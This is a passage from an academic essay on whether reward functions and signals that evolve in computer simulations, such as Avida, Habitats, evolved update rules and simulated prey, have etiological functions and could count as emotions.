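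Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, summarise their much larger project, published in *Nature*. Hundreds of agents can learn at once, each in its own environment, while sharing one update rule. The researchers trained a rule called Disco57 on 57 Atari games and tested it on two other collections of games. They then added those collections to the training set to produce Disco103, and tested both rules on three unseen games. The discovered rules matched or beat the best existing methods on several benchmarks, and improved as the number and variety of training environments grew. The agents also learned to predict large rewards and how varied their own future behaviour would be.

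Training Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 specialised processor cores, according to *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026). Gaspard used the same procedure on a much smaller scale, with 16 randomly generated games. The resulting rule did better than its untrained starting version on all 26 test games, but DQN, a well-known handwritten algorithm, did better on most of them. DQN also did better than Disco103 on four of the study's six human-designed games. This doesn't contradict the benchmark results, because Gaspard's agents were smaller than those used to train Disco103 and had far less time to learn. It does show that Disco103's advantage depends on the conditions.

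The agents in these projects have no descendants. Gaspard's program, for example, replaces each agent after 100,000 to a million steps. The new agent starts with a random network, and only the shared update rule carries over from one agent to the next.

### Evolution strategies and lineages

Some methods called "evolved" also lack separate lines of descent. In *Evolved Policy Gradients*, Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2018) gave simulated robots a learned *loss function*, a formula whose output an agent learns to reduce. In many of their tasks, the loss depends only on what the agent senses and does, not on the task reward. The researchers compare it to a beginning violinist's sense that a screech was a mistake, even with no teacher present.

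Their outer loop is an *evolution strategy*. It makes several copies of the loss function's parameters $\phi$ and adds different random noise to each. It trains new agents from scratch with each noisy copy, scores them by the task reward they earn once trained, and updates $\phi$:

$$\phi \leftarrow \phi + \frac{\delta}{V\sigma}\sum_{v=1}^{V} F_v\,\epsilon_v$$

Here $V$ is the number of noisy copies, $\epsilon_v$ is the noise in copy $v$ before scaling, $\sigma$ is the scale of the noise, $F_v$ is the average score of the agents that used that copy, and $\delta$ sets the size of the update.

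Suppose $\phi$ is a single number, currently 1, and the program tests two altered copies, 1.1 and 0.9. If their agents score 60 and 40, the formula moves $\phi$ towards 1.1. With $\delta = 0.0005$, the new value is 1.05. The program then discards both copies and makes new ones from 1.05.

The learned losses trained agents faster than a standard method on several tasks in which the robots' bodies or goals varied randomly. A learned loss could also train agents on a task outside the range of tasks used to learn it.

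We could describe each new $\phi$ as the child of all the noisy copies, which would give a single line of descent with one member per generation. A copy with a higher score has more influence on the next $\phi$, but it never has descendants of its own to compete with another copy's.

Loss functions can also evolve in separate lineages. In *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2021), Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues represented each loss function as a graph of operations that a program could mutate. According to a Google Research summary, the population size was about 300, and good loss functions appeared after 20,000 to 50,000 mutations. Some searches started from human-designed algorithms such as DQN. Another started from scratch on simple tasks and rediscovered temporal-difference learning, which adjusts values according to the prediction error. Gradient descent produced value-like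 predictions in the 2020 update rule, so we can't tell from a learning signal of this general kind whether selection or training produced it.

Trained networks can also have lineages. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Cheng and Jin, 2023) describes population-based training, in which a program compares two agents while they are still learning. The program replaces the worse agent's network and learning settings with copies of the better one's, and adds noise to the copied settings. Unlike the simulated prey, the copy therefore inherits what the better agent has learned so far.

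### Rewards written by language models

Language models can write reward functions as short computer programs. In Eureka, an influential system, the model writes a batch of reward functions, a separate agent trains with each, and the most successful one becomes the basis for the next batch. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the next batch may be worse, and that Eureka does not go back to the earlier reward function.

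Their own system keeps a pool of the five best rewards so far. In each later round, the language model writes 16 more. Some combine and alter two rewards from the pool, some refine the best one, and some are deliberately different. Under this scored selection, a new reward enters the pool only if the agent trained with it does better at the task than the agent trained with the pool's worst reward.

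Chang and colleagues compared average scores on six simulated robot tasks. They scaled the scores so that agents rewarded only for completing the task would score 0 and agents trained with an expert's handwritten reward would score 1. Their system averaged 2.49 and Eureka averaged 1.46. But more than half of their system's total came from one task involving a robot arm and a cabinet, in which the expert's reward had worked poorly. Without that task, the averages would be 1.36 and 1.13.

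### The survival rule in Habitats

Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, evolved rewards without setting a task. Each member of their population consists of a reward program and a policy trained with that reward. In every generation, the system tests every policy on every reward. If $F_{ki}$ is the score of policy $k$ on reward $i$, then pair $i$ survives only if

$$F_{ii} = \max_k F_{ki} \quad\text{and}\quad F_{ii} > F_{\text{random},i}$$

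In other words, no other policy may do better on the reward than the policy trained with it, and that policy must also beat random action. Suppose a population of three has these scores:

| | Reward A | Reward B | Reward C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Policy B | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Policy C | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| Random action | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Pairs A and C survive. Policy B does much better than random action on reward B, but policy C does even better on that reward, so pair B is removed. The rule therefore favours rewards that an agent can learn to obtain in the time available and that other policies do not obtain equally well by accident. A reward can meet these conditions even if it does nothing to keep an agent fed or safe.

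A language model called the Planner then decides how many new rewards to create. For each one, it chooses zero to three survivors as parents and writes an instruction, such as "gallop backward fast". A second model, the Mutator, writes the reward program. Surviving policies stay fixed, and each new reward gets a policy that learns from scratch, as newborn prey do.

The system worked in a card-handling world and with three simulated bodies: a cart balancing a pole, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged "cheetah". Some cheetahs evolved rewards for crawling and others for jumping on the spot. In the card world, early rewards were given for three cards in ascending order, and later ones also required equal gaps between them.

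In one lineage in the cart-pole world, the parent reward favoured spinning the pole quickly while keeping the cart near the centre of its track. The child reward inherited the preference for staying near the centre but favoured holding the pole upright and still instead of spinning it.

### Whether Habitats produced more variety

Bolouri and colleagues compared the full system with two simpler versions. In one, the Mutator altered surviving rewards without a Planner. In the other, it wrote new rewards without using any parents. All three versions used the same survival rule. The researchers measured diversity by comparing how each policy scored across all the rewards in its population. A diversity of 0 means that all the policies had the same pattern of scores, and higher numbers mean that the patterns differed more. The final averages over three runs were:

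| World | Full system | Mutation without Planner | No parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Cart and pole | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Hopper | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Cheetah | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The full system had the highest diversity in every world, but the results varied widely between runs. The Planner is also given the diversity score and told to try more radical changes when it is low, so the results partly show that a language model can raise a score when instructed to. They also compare each population only with its own rewards, which differ between versions.

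A further test avoided both problems. The researchers took 15 policies from each version's final card populations and trained a controller to switch between them on ten new tasks. After 10,000 practice episodes, the controller with policies from the full system won 62 percent of its comparisons with agents that had trained from scratch for 20,000 episodes, counting ties as half a win. The figures were 53 percent for mutation without the Planner and 47 percent for rewards written without parents. The evolved policies therefore helped with new tasks, though the comparison doesn't count the computation used to evolve them.

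Diversity did not always rise. In one card run, a policy trained on a complicated arithmetic reward beat the specialists on several simpler rewards, including the one for ascending order. Those specialists and their rewards disappeared, so the population became less diverse for a time. Later generations introduced new kinds of reward, such as patterns of prime numbers. With a more capable language model, the card world's final diversity reached 0.80, so diversity depends on the model that proposes rewards as well as the rule that selects them.

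Habitats falls between scored and unscored selection. A program compares the policies and removes some, but the scores come from rewards that are part of the population itself. The experimenters wrote the survival rule but did not specify what behaviour it should favour.

### What varies, what is copied and what is kept

Researchers use the word "population" for most of these systems, but it can mean either agents that share one rule or rules that compete with each other.

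| System | What varies | What is copied | What is kept, and why | Separate lineages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated prey | Reward weights | The parent's weights, with mutations | Weights of prey that leave descendants | Yes |
| Zheng and colleagues | Tasks and starting policies | One shared reward network | Adjustments expected to raise lifetime task reward | No |
| The 2020 and 2025 update rules | Environments and starting agents | One shared update rule | Adjustments expected to help agents collect more reward | No |
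| Houthooft and colleagues | Noise added to a loss function | One set of parameters | A shift towards the noise that led to higher scores | No |
| Co-Reyes and colleagues | Loss functions | Loss functions, with mutations | Loss functions that train agents well | Yes |
| Population-based training | Networks and learning settings | Both, with noise added to the settings | Those of the better agent | Yes |
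| Chang and colleagues | Reward programs | Parts of programs in the pool | The five with the best task scores | Yes |
| Habitats | Reward programs | Parts of up to three parents | Rewards whose own policies are best at them and beat random action | Yes, though some rewards have no parents |

When gradient descent adjusts a single reward network, only one version exists at a time, so no version can leave more copies than another. The 64 parallel lifetimes use the same reward, and the program discards the different policies they produce. It adjusts the reward by calculating how changes would affect the agents' success, without building and testing a rival reward. An evolution strategy does build and test rivals, but then merges the results into one set of parameters.

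Lineages are less clear when a language model writes the offspring. The model may copy a parent's code, keep only its general idea or add something from its own training, rather than make small random changes. Survivors in Habitats also pass unchanged into the next generation, so a reward can last for many generations without having any offspring. Whether lasting in this way could give the reward a function depends on whether retention without reproduction is enough, which is disputed.

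Copying can also begin after training ends. Google DeepMind released the finished Disco103 rule, and Gaspard used a copy of it to train new agents. Researchers may keep copying such a rule because it works well, even though it did not come from competing lineages.

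## Whether selection inside a computer creates real functions

A reward function that spreads through a simulated population because its bearers leave more copies has a history much like that of a zebra's stripes. The argument that it also has a function, as stripes do, runs as follows:

1. If variants reproduce at different rates because of what an inherited part of them does, and the part is common now for that reason, then the part has a function.
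2. Some programs reproduce, and their copies inherit small differences.
3. Some of these programs leave more copies than others because of what their parts do.
4. Therefore, parts of some programs have functions.

The argument's first premise restates the etiological definition without mentioning cells, genes or life. Critics either add a condition to that premise or deny that anything in a computer meets it.

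### Programs that copy themselves

The best candidates are programs that copy themselves. The ecologist Thomas Ray built the first successful system of such programs, Tierra, around 1990. Each program in Tierra has its own stretch of memory and contains instructions that copy it into another stretch, sometimes with errors. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* (Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues, 2013) reports that the only selective pressure was for fast copying. The programs became shorter because a short program takes less time to copy. The ancestor had 80 instructions, and the University of Delaware's *Messenger* reports that the smallest descendant had 22 and reproduced almost six times as fast. Some programs, which Ray called parasites, ran their neighbours' copying instructions instead of their own. Hosts immune to the parasites also evolved. Nobody had written a parasite or programmed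 the system to reward parasitism.

Avida, which Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and Titus Brown created in 1993, adds tasks. A program that reads numbers from its surroundings and outputs the correct result of a logical operation receives more processor time, so it copies itself sooner. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida to study how a complicated ability evolves. The hardest of their nine operations, EQU, compares two strings of 32 binary digits and gives a 1 wherever they agree. With four digits instead of 32, 1100 and 1010 would give 1001.

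Performing NOT doubles a program's share of processor time, AND multiplies it by 4, and EQU multiplies it by 32. These rewards multiply together, so a program that performs all three gets 256 times as much time as one of the same length that performs none. Each population began with 3,600 copies of a program that could copy itself but perform none of the operations. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations, but in none of another 50 where only EQU earned extra time, because selection there did not preserve the simpler operations from which programs could build it.

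In one population, the first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions. Lenski and colleagues replaced each in turn with a blank instruction and found that 35 were necessary for EQU. EQU then persisted in that population because mutants that lost it left fewer descendants. Lenski and colleagues also found that 20 of the 23 mutations that first produced EQU would have been harmful if EQU had earned nothing. These results show that programs reproduced more because they performed EQU, so by the etiological definition the 35 instructions have the function of performing it. Evidence of this kind is missing for the simulated prey's dislike of predators.

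The philosopher Robert Pennock, who took part in that study, argues in *Models, simulations, instantiations, and evidence* (2007) that a simulation always captures some relevant property of its target and omits another, and that our purposes determine which properties are relevant. The same system can therefore be a simulation in one respect and a real instance in another. Tierra and Avida simulate the evolution of organic life, but they are also instances of evolution. *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015) gives the usual reason, that Avida contains inheritance, variation and differences in fitness.

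If the line between simulation and instance depends on our purposes, functions in a computer might seem to depend on them too. A defender can reply that the etiological definition already specifies which properties matter: copying, inherited variation, and a difference in reproduction with the right cause. Our purposes do not affect whether a computer contains these.

### Simulated storms and copied code

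Stevan Harnad thought that artificial organisms were no more alive than a virtual furnace is hot. Olson (1997) quotes this comparison in *The Ontological Basis of Strong Artificial Life*. By the same reasoning, simulated selection would not actually select anything.

Some computer models of evolution represent selection without containing any. Suppose a fifth of a population carries a variant that doubles a carrier's number of offspring. In the next generation, the variant's share is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8), or one third. A computer can model this change by replacing 0.2 with 0.33, without copying any variant.

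In Tierra and Avida, instructions in one part of memory cause the same instructions to appear in another. *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) describes Avida runs as being much more like experiments than simulations, because the program must physically copy its information line by line. Copying requires only that one thing cause another to resemble it in the right respects, whereas wetness requires water. A photocopied letter is a real copy even though the original was in ink and the copy is in toner.

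Adami (2002), in *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life*, tries to extend the point to physical processes in general. A wave can be studied on a computer by solving its equations, or by making neighbouring memory locations affect each other as if springs joined them, so that a disturbance travels through the memory. Adami thinks the second wave would be real. However, the locations affect each other only because the processor reads numbers from some and writes new numbers to others, which is also how it would usually solve the equations. A weather model works in much the same way, so if this makes the wave real, it is hard to see why a simulated storm is not. The argument from copying is safer because it does not depend on this example.

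Kanagawa and Doya's simulation only represents prey eating and starving, but the copying in it is real. At each birth, the program writes four reward weights into a new record, based on the parent's four, and after a death it stops using the dead animal's record. The weights affect how long a record stays in use and how many others derive from it, so there is real selection among records.

It is harder to say what a negative weight is selected for. "Keeping away from predators" describes a relation between animals, and the computer contains no animals. A more cautious description is that the weight keeps the record out of conditions in which the program would remove it. That could be a real function of the weight even if talk of avoiding predators is only a convenience.

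### What a digital organism is made of

Enthusiasts for artificial life have claimed that some programs are alive. Olson asks which thing is supposed to be alive and finds problems with every answer.

A simulated organism cannot be a pattern of pure information, because such a pattern never changes. Corrupting one copy of a program leaves the program itself as it was. If the organism is an electronic process, then an elephant's metabolism has an equally good claim to be a living thing, and there are two elephants wherever we thought there was one. If the organism lives in a separate world that the program creates, then Olson asks why Tolkien did not create a planet of hobbits by writing about one. A computer model is more detailed than a novel, but adding detail to a description does not make it true of anything. Olson thinks the most defensible answer is that the organism is a material object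 inside the machine, a spidery thing of metal and silicon that dies when the program stops.

The argument about functions can avoid most of this, because a thing can have a function without being an organism. Hearts do, and Millikan also attributes functions to learned behaviours and artifacts. A function does require something that gets copied, and Olson's distinction between a program and its copies provides it. Each copy is a state of some piece of hardware at a certain time, and it can change, disappear and have effects. Copying a program puts existing memory into a new state without adding an object to the machine. But emotions are states too, so anyone who attributes functions to emotions can hardly object that a copy is only a state.

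A smaller problem is deciding which copies of a program count as offspring. A computer may hold a running program's instructions both in its main memory and in a faster memory near the processor, but the second copy is not offspring. In Avida, one reasonable rule is to count only copies that receive their own share of processor time and can copy themselves.

### Selection as a filter

García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023), in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, object to etiological functions in general. They compare selection to a sieve, which lets some things through and blocks others but does no physical work. Hearts can spread only if they already pump blood, and animals must use energy to produce more offspring than will survive. Selection therefore requires traits that already work. If we explain the function of today's hearts by the functions of earlier hearts, we need to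 explain the earlier functions too, and García-Valdecasas and Deacon think this regress never ends.

Some philosophers define function by the work an organism does at each moment to resist decay, rather than by selection. For example, a mammal constantly loses heat through its skin, and one function of its metabolism is to replace that heat. Programs in Avida would meet this standard poorly, even if the selection among them is real. They run their own copying instructions, but they do nothing to maintain the power supply that keeps their memory intact.

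An etiological theorist can stop the regress at the first useful variant. Suppose an early animal was born with a vessel that happened to pulse and move fluid around its body. Moving fluid helped the animal before it was a function, and it became a function after it had helped the trait spread. The theorist can also agree that a sieve does not produce anything, but the size of its holes still explains why all the grains underneath are small.

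The objection applies to hearts as much as to programs. People who hold that an emotion must have an etiological function have already rejected García-Valdecasas and Deacon's view of function, so they would need some other reason to accept etiological functions in animals but not in evolved programs.

### Dogs, cows and bacteria

A designer's involvement might be a reason to doubt that selection inside a computer creates real functions. Popa (2020) argues in *Artificial Life and 'Nature's Purposes'* that we can explain an animal's behaviour by what helped its ancestors survive, whereas the behaviour of artificial creatures depends on their makers' research aims. When researchers call such creatures autonomous, they may be projecting their own goals onto the creatures.

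Popa's main example is the xenobot, a small cluster of living frog cells. An evolutionary algorithm searched for designs that could perform tasks such as moving or carrying objects, and researchers then shaped cells from frog embryos to match. The xenobots Popa discusses, described in 2020, could not reproduce, and none descended from an earlier xenobot. Their behaviour therefore had no evolutionary history of its own, although their designs had competed with others inside the computer.

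Popa also argues that when evolution takes place entirely within a computer, a virtual creature survives because it fits the programmer's criterion, not because of an effect of its traits. But both explanations can be true. If the criterion is distance walked, a creature with strong legs fits it because the legs carry it further, so this effect is part of the reason later creatures have strong legs.

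Dog breeding suggests that traits can have functions even when a designer selects them for a goal. A shepherd who breeds only from dogs that circle sheep without biting them has a clear goal and chooses the parents. Yet later dogs circle sheep because circling led people to breed from their ancestors, and a sheepdog that attacks the flock seems defective as a sheepdog.

Kingma (2020), in *Functions and Health at the Interface of Biology and Technology*, argues that selection by humans is a form of natural selection and can produce biological functions. Kingma's example is Holstein cows, which produce far more milk than their calves need. Their high yield is common because it leads people to feed, protect and breed them. Kingma compares the milk to nectar, which attracts bees, and to the sweet liquid with which aphids reward the ants that guard them. In each case, one species spreads by offering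 something to another.

Popa replies that people intend cows to produce milk, but cows never intended people to digest it. Breeders also start with traits that natural selection has already shaped, and Popa regards the results as natural functions that people have modified or taken over. That starting point distinguishes cows from programs, whose ancestors a programmer may have written. But natural selection did not produce the Holstein's extra milk, so if its high yield has a function, that function came from breeding.

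In 1866, Alfred Russel Wallace wrote to Darwin that comparing nature with a breeder made nature seem to choose, as García-Valdecasas and Deacon recount. Wallace's complaint is a reason not to attribute intentions to nature, but it does not show that a breeder's choices affect a population differently than predators or the weather do.

Laboratory evolution of bacteria is a harder case for Popa, because nobody chooses which bacteria reproduce. Researchers provide a flask and some food, and the bacteria that multiply fastest take over. Suppose the researchers add an antibiotic out of curiosity, and the bacteria evolve a pump that expels it. The pump's function is to expel the drug, because that effect is why bacteria with pumps replaced those without. This is true even though the researchers set up the experiment for their own aims.

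Adami compares Avida to an experiment in which the environment is artificial but the inhabitants are real. According to *Digital Evolution*, he wanted it to be an experimental system like Richard Lenski's populations of *E. coli*. The comparison works well for programs that compete for memory and processor time, but less well for programs ranked directly by a score.

Popa's doubts about autonomy could still be justified. A sheepdog's circling has a function even though the shepherd chose the job. An evolved program could likewise have functional parts without setting its own goals.

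### Whose functions a score produces

In *Aesthetically Evolved Virtual Pets*, Ray describes how much control people can have over digital evolution. At one extreme, they start a population of self-replicating programs and then only watch. At the other, they control all reproduction and selection, either through an automatic program or by picking the parents by eye, as plant breeders do.

Ray bred virtual creatures made of jointed blocks. One series began with a creature that hardly moved, and Ray kept choosing offspring that moved more. One of the offspring exploded because the forces on it became too great for the physics software. Ray selected it because an explosion involves a lot of movement. He then bred from descendants that took longer and longer to explode, until they no longer exploded. The final creature's parts still scatter, spin and pull back together, because Ray liked its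 ancestors' movements.

Ray also wanted to evolve creatures "to love", a goal Ray calls the appearance of affection. An automatic program would select them for moving towards each other, then for touching, and finally for moving while in contact. So far, Ray had completed only a score for following an object. If the full plan worked, the etiological function of the behaviour would be to bring bodies together and keep them moving, because that is what the program would have rewarded. Affection would not explain why the behaviour had spread, even if an observer might see it there.

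A score may also favour a trait that the experimenter never wanted. When several blocks in one of Ray's creatures overlap, the software can give them too much drag and make them move unnaturally fast. Selection for swimming speed could therefore spread overlapping blocks through the population. Under the etiological definition, their function would be to exploit this flaw, because a trait's function comes from whatever caused it to be copied. The experimenter's intention matters only as far as the score reflects it.

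Such functions are the agent's own in one sense, even though someone else wrote the score, because the functional part belongs to the agent and is there because of its effects in earlier agents. They may not be its own in the sense of benefiting it. The foraging agents of Sequeira and colleagues were selected for the next generation for catching prey, but the prey did not keep them alive.

However, an etiological function does not have to benefit the individual. Kingma mentions a vet's remark that Holstein cows are bred to the brink of physical collapse, yet their high milk yield has made them very common. García-Valdecasas and Deacon use the example of a worker bee that dies defending its colony to argue that a function must benefit something, such as a lineage, if not the individual. A lineage of reward formulas could benefit in this minimal sense by lasting and spreading. Requiring that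 the agent itself have something at stake would add a condition to the etiological definition.

### From Avida to a genetic algorithm

Avida provides the strongest support for the premise that programs really reproduce. Each program contains the instructions for copying itself, and a mutation in those instructions can stop it from reproducing. The general premise that selection creates functions is harder to defend, because researchers decide which operations are rewarded with processor time. *Evolution of genetic organization in digital organisms* describes Avida as combining an intrinsic standard, self-reproduction, with an external one set by the researcher.

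Two instructions in the same program can therefore depend on the researcher to different degrees. A copying instruction would be useful whichever operations earned processor time, but most of the mutations that produced EQU would have been harmful if researchers had not rewarded it. Someone who thinks that a designer's involvement rules out real functions could accept that the copying instruction has one and deny that the instructions for EQU do. The copying instruction also involves some design, because the researchers wrote the ancestor's copying code by hand, but selection has maintained that code since.

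Kanagawa and Doya's world has no task like EQU and no score, so the experimenters' aims affect selection only through the rules of birth, death and energy. The premise about reproduction is more doubtful here. The prey do not copy themselves. A separate part of the program produces each child when a parent has enough energy, and mutations in the reward weights cannot damage that process. But organisms also rely on others to reproduce. Many flowers need bees, and Kingma gives two more extreme cases. Soldier ants spread their traits by helping their queen to breed, and growers produce seedless watermelons each season by crossing two kinds that have seeds. If the seedlessness of watermelons can have a function, it should not matter much that the prey's weights need outside help to spread.

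The premise that parts spread because of what they do is also somewhat less secure for the prey, because the evidence is less direct than it is for EQU.

In a genetic algorithm with a score, the program also does the copying, so the premise about reproduction is as open to doubt as it is for the prey. It is often easier to show that a part spread because of its effects, since the score determines what leads to copying and an experimenter can remove the part and measure the change. The general premise about functions is the most open to doubt. Popa would deny that ranking agents by an experimenter's criterion can give them the same kind of functions that animals have. Kingma places the functions of organisms and engineered things on a continuum, because engineers also copy, vary and select their designs. To side with Popa, a critic would have to explain why a written score prevents functions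 when a farmer's preference for high-yielding cows does not.

An exhaustive search, such as the one for the boxes world, fails at an earlier step in the argument because no reward function on its list is a copy of another.

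## Whether the evolved signals count as emotions on history-based accounts

Even if selection inside a computer can create functions, a particular evolved signal may not have one. A reward weight can spread by chance, or because agents inherit it together with a more useful weight. A signal that has a function may still lack other features of an emotion.

Many of the prey in Kanagawa and Doya's simulations evolved a negative weight for seeing predators, and Kanagawa and Doya call this weight "fear-like". *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions* explains that animal researchers usually add "-like" to avoid taking a position on whether the animal consciously feels anything. For the simulated prey, "-like" should also leave open whether the weight does for them what fear does for animals.

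### Whether the dislike of predators was selected

Rama quotes four conditions for an etiological function, and two of them are easy to check. Prey inherit their parent's weight with a random change, and every run contained some prey with positive weights and some with negative ones. It is harder to show that prey with negative weights left more offspring, and that they did so because the weights made them avoid predators.

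In the run that split into two branches, the branch that mostly disliked predators started smaller and later overtook the other. This could have happened by chance. In a population of 350 where every animal has the same chance of surviving and reproducing, a branch with 40 percent of the animals will typically gain or lose about 18 percentage points over 50 generations, or roughly a million steps. The number of prey also rose and fell, which makes such chance shifts larger.

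The comparison between predators with different mouths is better evidence, because prey evolved a stronger dislike of predators that could catch them more easily. However, the comparison combines the prey from five runs in each setting, so one or two unusual runs could account for much of the difference.

Kanagawa and Doya recorded how many offspring each prey animal had, so some useful evidence may already exist. Late in the branching run, the prey that were attracted to each other included some with positive predator weights and some with negative ones. Comparing how many offspring these animals had would show whether a dislike of predators is associated with having more offspring when attraction to other prey is about the same. But animals with similar predator weights are often close relatives, so they may share some other advantage.

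### Experiments that could show selection

A dummy weight, an extra number that prey inherit with the usual mutations but that has no effect on their reward, would help measure the effect of chance. Because prey pass on all their numbers together, the dummy would spread whenever its carriers did well for other reasons. If most of twenty dummies ended up as far from zero as the predator weight, the size of that weight would not be evidence of selection.

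Researchers in artificial life also use a *neutral shadow*, a second simulation with the same sequence of births and deaths, in which the program picks at random which individuals reproduce and die. The prey simulations took about 40 hours on a computer with a powerful graphics processor, but a shadow could run thousands of times because it needs no physics or learning. It would show how far weights drift without any selection, while a dummy would also show how far selection on other weights can shift them.

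An experimenter could test whether the predator weight itself matters by giving half of the newborns in each branch a predator weight from the other branch and leaving their other weights unchanged. The exchange should happen at birth, because the weight affects behaviour only by changing what an animal learns. Suppose solitary prey then average 1.2 offspring with their own predator weight and 0.9 with the other branch's, while social prey average 1 with either weight. In that case, the dislike of predators would help solitary prey and make no difference to social prey.

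Repeating the exchange with predators that cannot eat would show how the dislike helps. If it helps by keeping prey from being eaten, its advantage should disappear. If the advantage remains, the dislike must help in some other way, perhaps by making prey keep still and save energy. This is a real possibility, because inactive groups of prey gathered along the walls. Kanagawa and Doya excluded the area near the walls, almost a quarter of the square, when they measured how prey reacted to predators.

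An experimenter could also save the state of the world just after the branches split and restart it many times with different random events. If the solitary branch nearly always won, its success in the original run was probably not luck. Replays alone would not identify which of its weights was responsible, so half of them should start with the predator weights swapped between the branches.

A trait's persistence alone is weaker evidence than any of these tests. Bedau and Packard (1992), in *Measurement of Evolutionary Activity, Teleology, and Life*, measured adaptation in simulated bugs by how persistently the bugs *used* new genes, because a gene can persist without doing anything. Each of a bug's 1,024 strategy genes sets how the bug moves when it senses a particular pattern of food. Moving uses 10 units of food per unit of distance, so the longest move, of 15 units, uses three times the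 50 units a bug can eat at once. Bedau and Packard argue that a gene in persistent use must bring in enough food to replace what its moves use, or it would have disappeared.

This argument is less convincing for the prey. Prey incur no direct penalty for having a predator weight, so they could go on using a useless one. The bugs also sometimes mate and mix their genes, which breaks up accidental combinations. Adding mating to the prey's world would help separate the predator weight from the weights it happens to be inherited with.

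### Avoiding predators or avoiding a sensor reading

Even if these tests showed that the dislike spread because of its effects, its function could be to keep prey away from predators or merely to keep one sensor's reading low. Philosophers discuss a similar puzzle about frogs, which snap at flies but also at other small, dark, moving things.

In the simulation, only predators affect this reading, so the two descriptions nearly coincide. They differ when a prey animal turns its back, because the reading drops to zero even if a predator is right behind it. An animal that learned to turn away and stay put would lose no further points, but the predator could still eat it. An animal that ran away would lower the reading and also survive. If the dislike spread by protecting prey, it did so by keeping them away from predators. In Sober's terms, there was selection for distance from predators but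 only selection of a low sensor reading, so the function would be to keep prey away from predators.

A critic could object that the weight only multiplies a sensor reading and cannot respond to predators as such. This is true, but the etiological definition depends on which effects led to the weight being copied, not on how it works. The definition also allows for mistakes, so if an experimenter added harmless decoys that set off the predator sensor, prey that fled from them would be in error.

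Another question is which part of the prey might be an emotion. The inherited weight stays the same for life, whereas fear comes and goes. If anything in the prey resembles an episode of fear, it is the penalty that begins when a predator comes into view. That penalty could get its function from the weight, because the weight affects the prey only by producing the penalty.

### Other signals under the same test

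| Signal | Inherited variation | Evidence of selection for its effects | Probable function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike of predators | Yes | Moderate | Keeping prey away from predators |
| Rewards from exhaustive search | No | None | None |
| Hunger | Yes | Strong | Keeping families from crowding together |
| Mood under punishment | Yes | Weak | Unclear |
| Neuromodulation in mazes | Yes | Strong | Controlling when and how connections change |

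The search through 54,000 reward functions for the boxes world found rewards that suited the agent very well, but no candidate descended from another. The program tried each candidate repeatedly with different learning settings, which made copies of a sort, but poor candidates got as many trials as good ones. The winner would have been on the list even if it had scored worst, so its success does not explain why it was there.

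A relevant history could begin after the search, if researchers gave the winning reward function to new agents because it had worked well. The new copies of the function would then exist because of what earlier copies did. That might satisfy Millikan's definition of a proper function, but not Neander's, unless the researchers' choice counts as natural selection.

The evidence for hunger is much stronger, because Scheutz and Sloman compared agents with and without it and also watched it evolve. But hunger was advantageous because it kept families from crowding together, so an evolved state can have a different function from the animal state it is named after.

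Functions are harder to identify when agents have more complicated needs. In *Alife Model of Evolutionary Emergence of Purposeful Adaptive Behavior*, Burtsev describes agents that need both energy and reproduction, and whose motivations guide them as they move, eat grass, rest and mate. The population evolved purposeful behaviour and a simple hierarchy in the agents' control systems. A motivation to eat could spread there because it keeps agents alive, because it gives them energy to reproduce, or for both reasons, and the evolution of purposeful behaviour does not by itself show which.

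The main evidence for mood is that it made agents eat less after losing energy, which suits a world with punishment. Nobody has compared the descendants of agents with and without this link between mood and eating.

There is better evidence that the maze networks' modulating neurons have an etiological function. Once mutations could no longer add new ones, the networks kept these neurons only where they could influence learning. The simulated bees' avoidance of uncertain flowers, by contrast, was a by-product of fast learning, so it has no etiological function.

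### What a function leaves out

The history requirement is necessary but not sufficient for emotion. Hearts, sweat glands, the blink reflex and the instructions that a program in Avida uses to compare numbers all have functions, but none of them are emotions. Anyone who accepts the requirement must still explain which functional states are emotions.

Anderson and Adolphs (2014), in *A Framework for Studying Emotions Across Phylogeny*, offer an account that does not depend on resemblance to particular human emotions. They regard an emotion as a central state of the nervous system that causes behaviour, bodily changes and shifts in attention. To find such states in other species, they suggest looking for behaviour with these marks:

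- **Valence:** Opposite states produce opposite behaviour, such as approach and withdrawal.
- **Scalability:** The state varies in strength, and a stronger state can produce a different response. An octopus camouflages itself from a distant threat, but squirts ink and flees from a near one.
- **Persistence:** The state can outlast its trigger. Fruit flies stay restless for a while after repeated puffs of air.
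- **Generalisation:** Many triggers can cause the state, and it affects responses to unrelated things. After experimenters shook honeybees vigorously, the bees responded more pessimistically to ambiguous smells.

The prey's penalty for seeing predators has valence, since it teaches the prey to withdraw. It also scales with danger. With a weight of −20, a prey animal loses 0.5 points per step at a sensor reading of 0.25 and 2 points per step on contact. But the penalty has only one kind of trigger and stops when the trigger does.

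If two prey have identical networks, surroundings, speed and energy, and one has just escaped from a predator, it has the same chance of taking any given action as the other until its network next updates. A chase can briefly affect an animal's later actions through its speed, which is one of the network's inputs, but this is far from a lasting state of alarm.

In Scheutz and Sloman's agents, hunger varies in strength and can last a long time, but it ends when energy recovers and affects only the attraction to food. Researchers also disagree about whether hunger in real animals is an emotion. Anderson and Adolphs use it as an example of an internal state that changes perception, because hungry flies become more sensitive to sugar. They mention that it is sometimes called a "homeostatic emotion", but Adolphs now excludes it from the emotions.

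The modulating signals in the maze networks can be positive or negative and vary in strength, but they reach only a few connections and don't have to last.

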